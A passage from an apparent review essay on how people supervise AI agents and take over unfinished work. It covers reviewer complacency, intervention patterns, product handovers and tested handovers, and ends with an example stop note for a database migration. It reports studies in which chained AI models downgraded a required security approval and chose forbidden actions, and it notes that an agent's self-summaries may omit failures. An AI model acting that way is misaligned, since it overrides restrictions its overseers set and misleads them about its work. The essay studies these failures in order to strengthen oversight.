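The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. In its most relevant evidence, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking, including a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions, but an essay-writing study can't show much about supervising a coding agent. The evidence that people check work carelessly is therefore stronger than the evidence of lasting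 damage to their abilities, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

Their proposed measures fall into six groups, and some would help at the moment the agent returns the work:

- Add some friction, for example by asking the user to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption behind an approval.
- Ask for fewer and better decisions, for example by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together.
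- Monitor the quality of oversight, for example by planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.
- Train people to evaluate the agent's work, and have them regularly do the task without AI.
- Schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- Give the job to people with the right expertise, and don't reward them for approving as much as possible.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and they depend on the same attention that long supervision wears out. That is a good reason to limit the number of decisions, but the content of a prompt still matters. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt more than halved the share of unsafe approvals compared with the simplest one.

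Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months to find out who is right.

### When people step in

To write a useful explanation, designers need to know why people take over. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, or couldn't handle part of a page, such as a drop-down menu. They also did so when it didn't follow their preferences, which they sometimes hadn't stated. For example, a person might not think to name a brand of toothpaste until the agent is about to buy the wrong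 one.

The participants shared control with the agent in four ways. Some rarely intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, some stepped in early to make a small correction and then handed control back, and some alternated with the agent throughout. Someone who plans to finish the task needs a full account of its state. Someone making a small correction needs to know only about the current step, but the agent then has to find out what the person changed.

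*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 professional designers working on a shared canvas with an agent. In 69 percent of the 255 turns, the designer left the agent completely alone at some point. Poor work by the agent prompted designers to act in 15 percent of turns, and a misunderstanding of the task did so in 11 percent.

Designers who did not know what the agent could do tended to watch without intervening, even when something went wrong, because they wanted to see what it would do. The people who know least about an agent may be the slowest to correct it. These designers could watch the work as it progressed, which is harder when an agent is changing a database.

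The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. An agent that returns unfinished work should therefore state how it interpreted the task, what it assumed and what it changed beyond the request, all of which a list of completed steps could leave out.

### What products pass on, and whether anyone checks

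Customer-service products already hand conversations from a software agent to a person. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes what three of them pass on. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables (stored values such as an order number). Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what it tried. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the complete history in the same email thread.

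In their November paper, Zhu and colleagues observe that Copilot Studio's documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the person receiving this material understood it. The other two examples also show only that information reaches the person. A company might check understanding in its own training, but the handover feature doesn't.

In a proposed pattern called "tested handover", an organisation tests the people taking over before it relies on the handover. They have to explain what their responsibility covers, apply the relevant knowledge, find the right experts and identify what remains unresolved. The organisation notes any gaps, clarifies them and updates the shared records. It repeats the test when staff leave or the assumptions change. Passing the test doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to take over.

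Tests take time, and records of individual competence can become intrusive. Zhu and colleagues also warn that people can repeat a message correctly without fully understanding it. They examined their approach only through imagined cases, so nobody yet knows how much a test would improve handovers. A test would still check more than UN Regulation 157 does for cars, where the driver only has to look in the right direction.

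Hospitals have more experience with structured handovers. Formats such as I-PASS and SBAR prompt staff to cover the same points each time, and Bishop and colleagues cite studies that link these formats to fewer medical errors. The researchers' own program combines system logs with workers' notes. In 13 test cases, its reports preserved more useful information than either source alone and contained much less misinformation than reports from a language model that simply summarised both sources. But the researchers estimated usefulness from how much searching a report would save, and nobody took over the work.

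An agent's summary of its own work may omit a failure, just as a driving model's written reasoning may not match what the car does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions.

Researchers have started to measure directly the harm a poor handover does. *Handoff Debt* (2026) defines this harm as the extra work a successor has to do because the handover left something out, and *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests how well a successor can continue from recorded work. In both papers, the successor is another AI model, so the results may not apply to people.

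### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A summary can mention a problem and still lose the instruction to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment with chains of AI models and no human participants.

In one example, a company wants to send a document to a supplier, but the required security approval is missing. A first model correctly identifies this as a reason to stop. A second model writes a handover in which it describes the approval as a formality to complete later. A third model reads the handover, acknowledges that the approval is missing, and asks to send the document anyway.

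The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes. When the handover passed on the original restriction directly, the restriction always stayed in force and the receiving model never chose a forbidden action. When the handover left the approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, the restriction lost its force in 76.7 percent of episodes, and the model chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent. After repeated summarising, the restriction lost its force in 97.2 percent of episodes, and the model chose a forbidden action in 31.9 percent.

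Sun and colleagues then took 64 handovers, most of them already damaged, and tried to repair them by restoring four facts: that work must stop, what has to happen first, who can authorise it, and what to do in the meantime. Each version went through two runs, giving these results:

| Version of the handover | Model recognised the restriction | Model chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
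| All four facts restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other three | 90.6–92.2% | 0.0% |
| No repair, but a reminder to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The reminder prevented nearly all the forbidden actions, but the handover was still as misleading as before, so anyone who read it later without the reminder could make the same mistake.

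The high failure rates partly reflect the study's design. The researchers told the receiving model to treat the handover as authoritative and to carry on if it contained only a caveat, and many of the handovers were deliberately worded to play down the problem. A person might be suspicious and phone the security team. But a person who sees only the summary cannot know that a "formality" was once a firm requirement, so it seems sensible to copy restrictions word for word instead of summarising them.

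### What carries over from vehicles

Research on software supports some of the findings from vehicles. In Hossain and colleagues' study, as in the drone experiment, explanations led to better choices. Some of the original evidence that passive monitoring weakens people's grasp of a situation came from computer tasks, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment with an expert system. Agents also fail silently. In 152 of Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people.

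Other findings apply to software agents only by analogy. Matsuo and colleagues taught drivers a car's limits by explaining each handover afterwards. An agent could do the same for its users, but the experiment involved only driving. Early notice helps drivers prepare, so an hour's notice that an agent will need a decision might also help an office worker. The drone results suggest that a message should warn against any obvious action that would fail, which seems just as important when the unfinished work involves a database.

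The driving figures, a takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a limit of six words, don't apply to software agents because they come from the need to control a moving car. An agent that has paused safely can use a whole page, although a busy person may not read it.

### A note for a half-finished database change

Suppose a company is about to start using a new billing program that reads prices in pence, while its database stores them in pounds. An agent has been converting the invoices since the morning. It stops at 16:10, when it finds some in euros, and leaves this note:

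| Heading | Note |
|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | STOP. Do not continue until Maria Lind in finance decides how to store invoices in euros. The instructions covered only pounds. |
| Open decision | 2,300 of the remaining invoices are in euros. Store them in euro cents, or convert them to pence? Without an answer, postpone the new billing program. |
| Deadline | 22:15 today. The remaining work takes 3 hours 36 minutes, and the new program starts at 02:00. |
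| Goal | Change invoice amounts from pounds to pence for the new billing program. |
| State | Invoices 1 to 840,000 are in pence. Invoices 840,001 to 1,200,000 are unchanged. Restarting from invoice 1 would multiply the converted amounts by 100 again. The agent has paused the old billing program. |
| What cannot be undone | Before the pause, the old program emailed 57 customers bills that were 100 times too high. Restoring this morning's backup would erase today's payments. |

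The first two rows contain the four facts that Sun and colleagues restored. They come first so that a receiver who reads no further still knows enough to avoid doing harm. The warning against restarting is included because restarting is the obvious response to a program that has stopped halfway.

The agent has to calculate the deadline. It converts 100,000 invoices an hour, so the remaining 360,000 will take 3.6 hours. To finish by 02:00, it has to resume by 22:24, and the deadline in the note leaves a nine-minute margin. If the note gave only the 02:00 start, someone could reasonably leave the decision until midnight, when it would be too late. A car's time budget also has to include the time needed for the manoeuvre.

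The agent should take the counts from the database and its log, so that the note doesn't depend on the model's memory of what it did. It should also link each entry to the relevant records and mark anything it hasn't checked, such as whether other programs read the same invoices.

In a tested handover, the receiver would have to answer a question before restarting the conversion, such as "Invoices 500,000 and 900,000 are both in pounds sterling, and both show 4,500. How much does each customer owe?" The answers are £45 and £4,500, because the agent has converted the first invoice but not the second. Someone who gives the same answer for both hasn't understood the state of the database and shouldn't restart the work yet. This question is better than asking who has to decide about the euros, which would show only that the person can find a name in the note.
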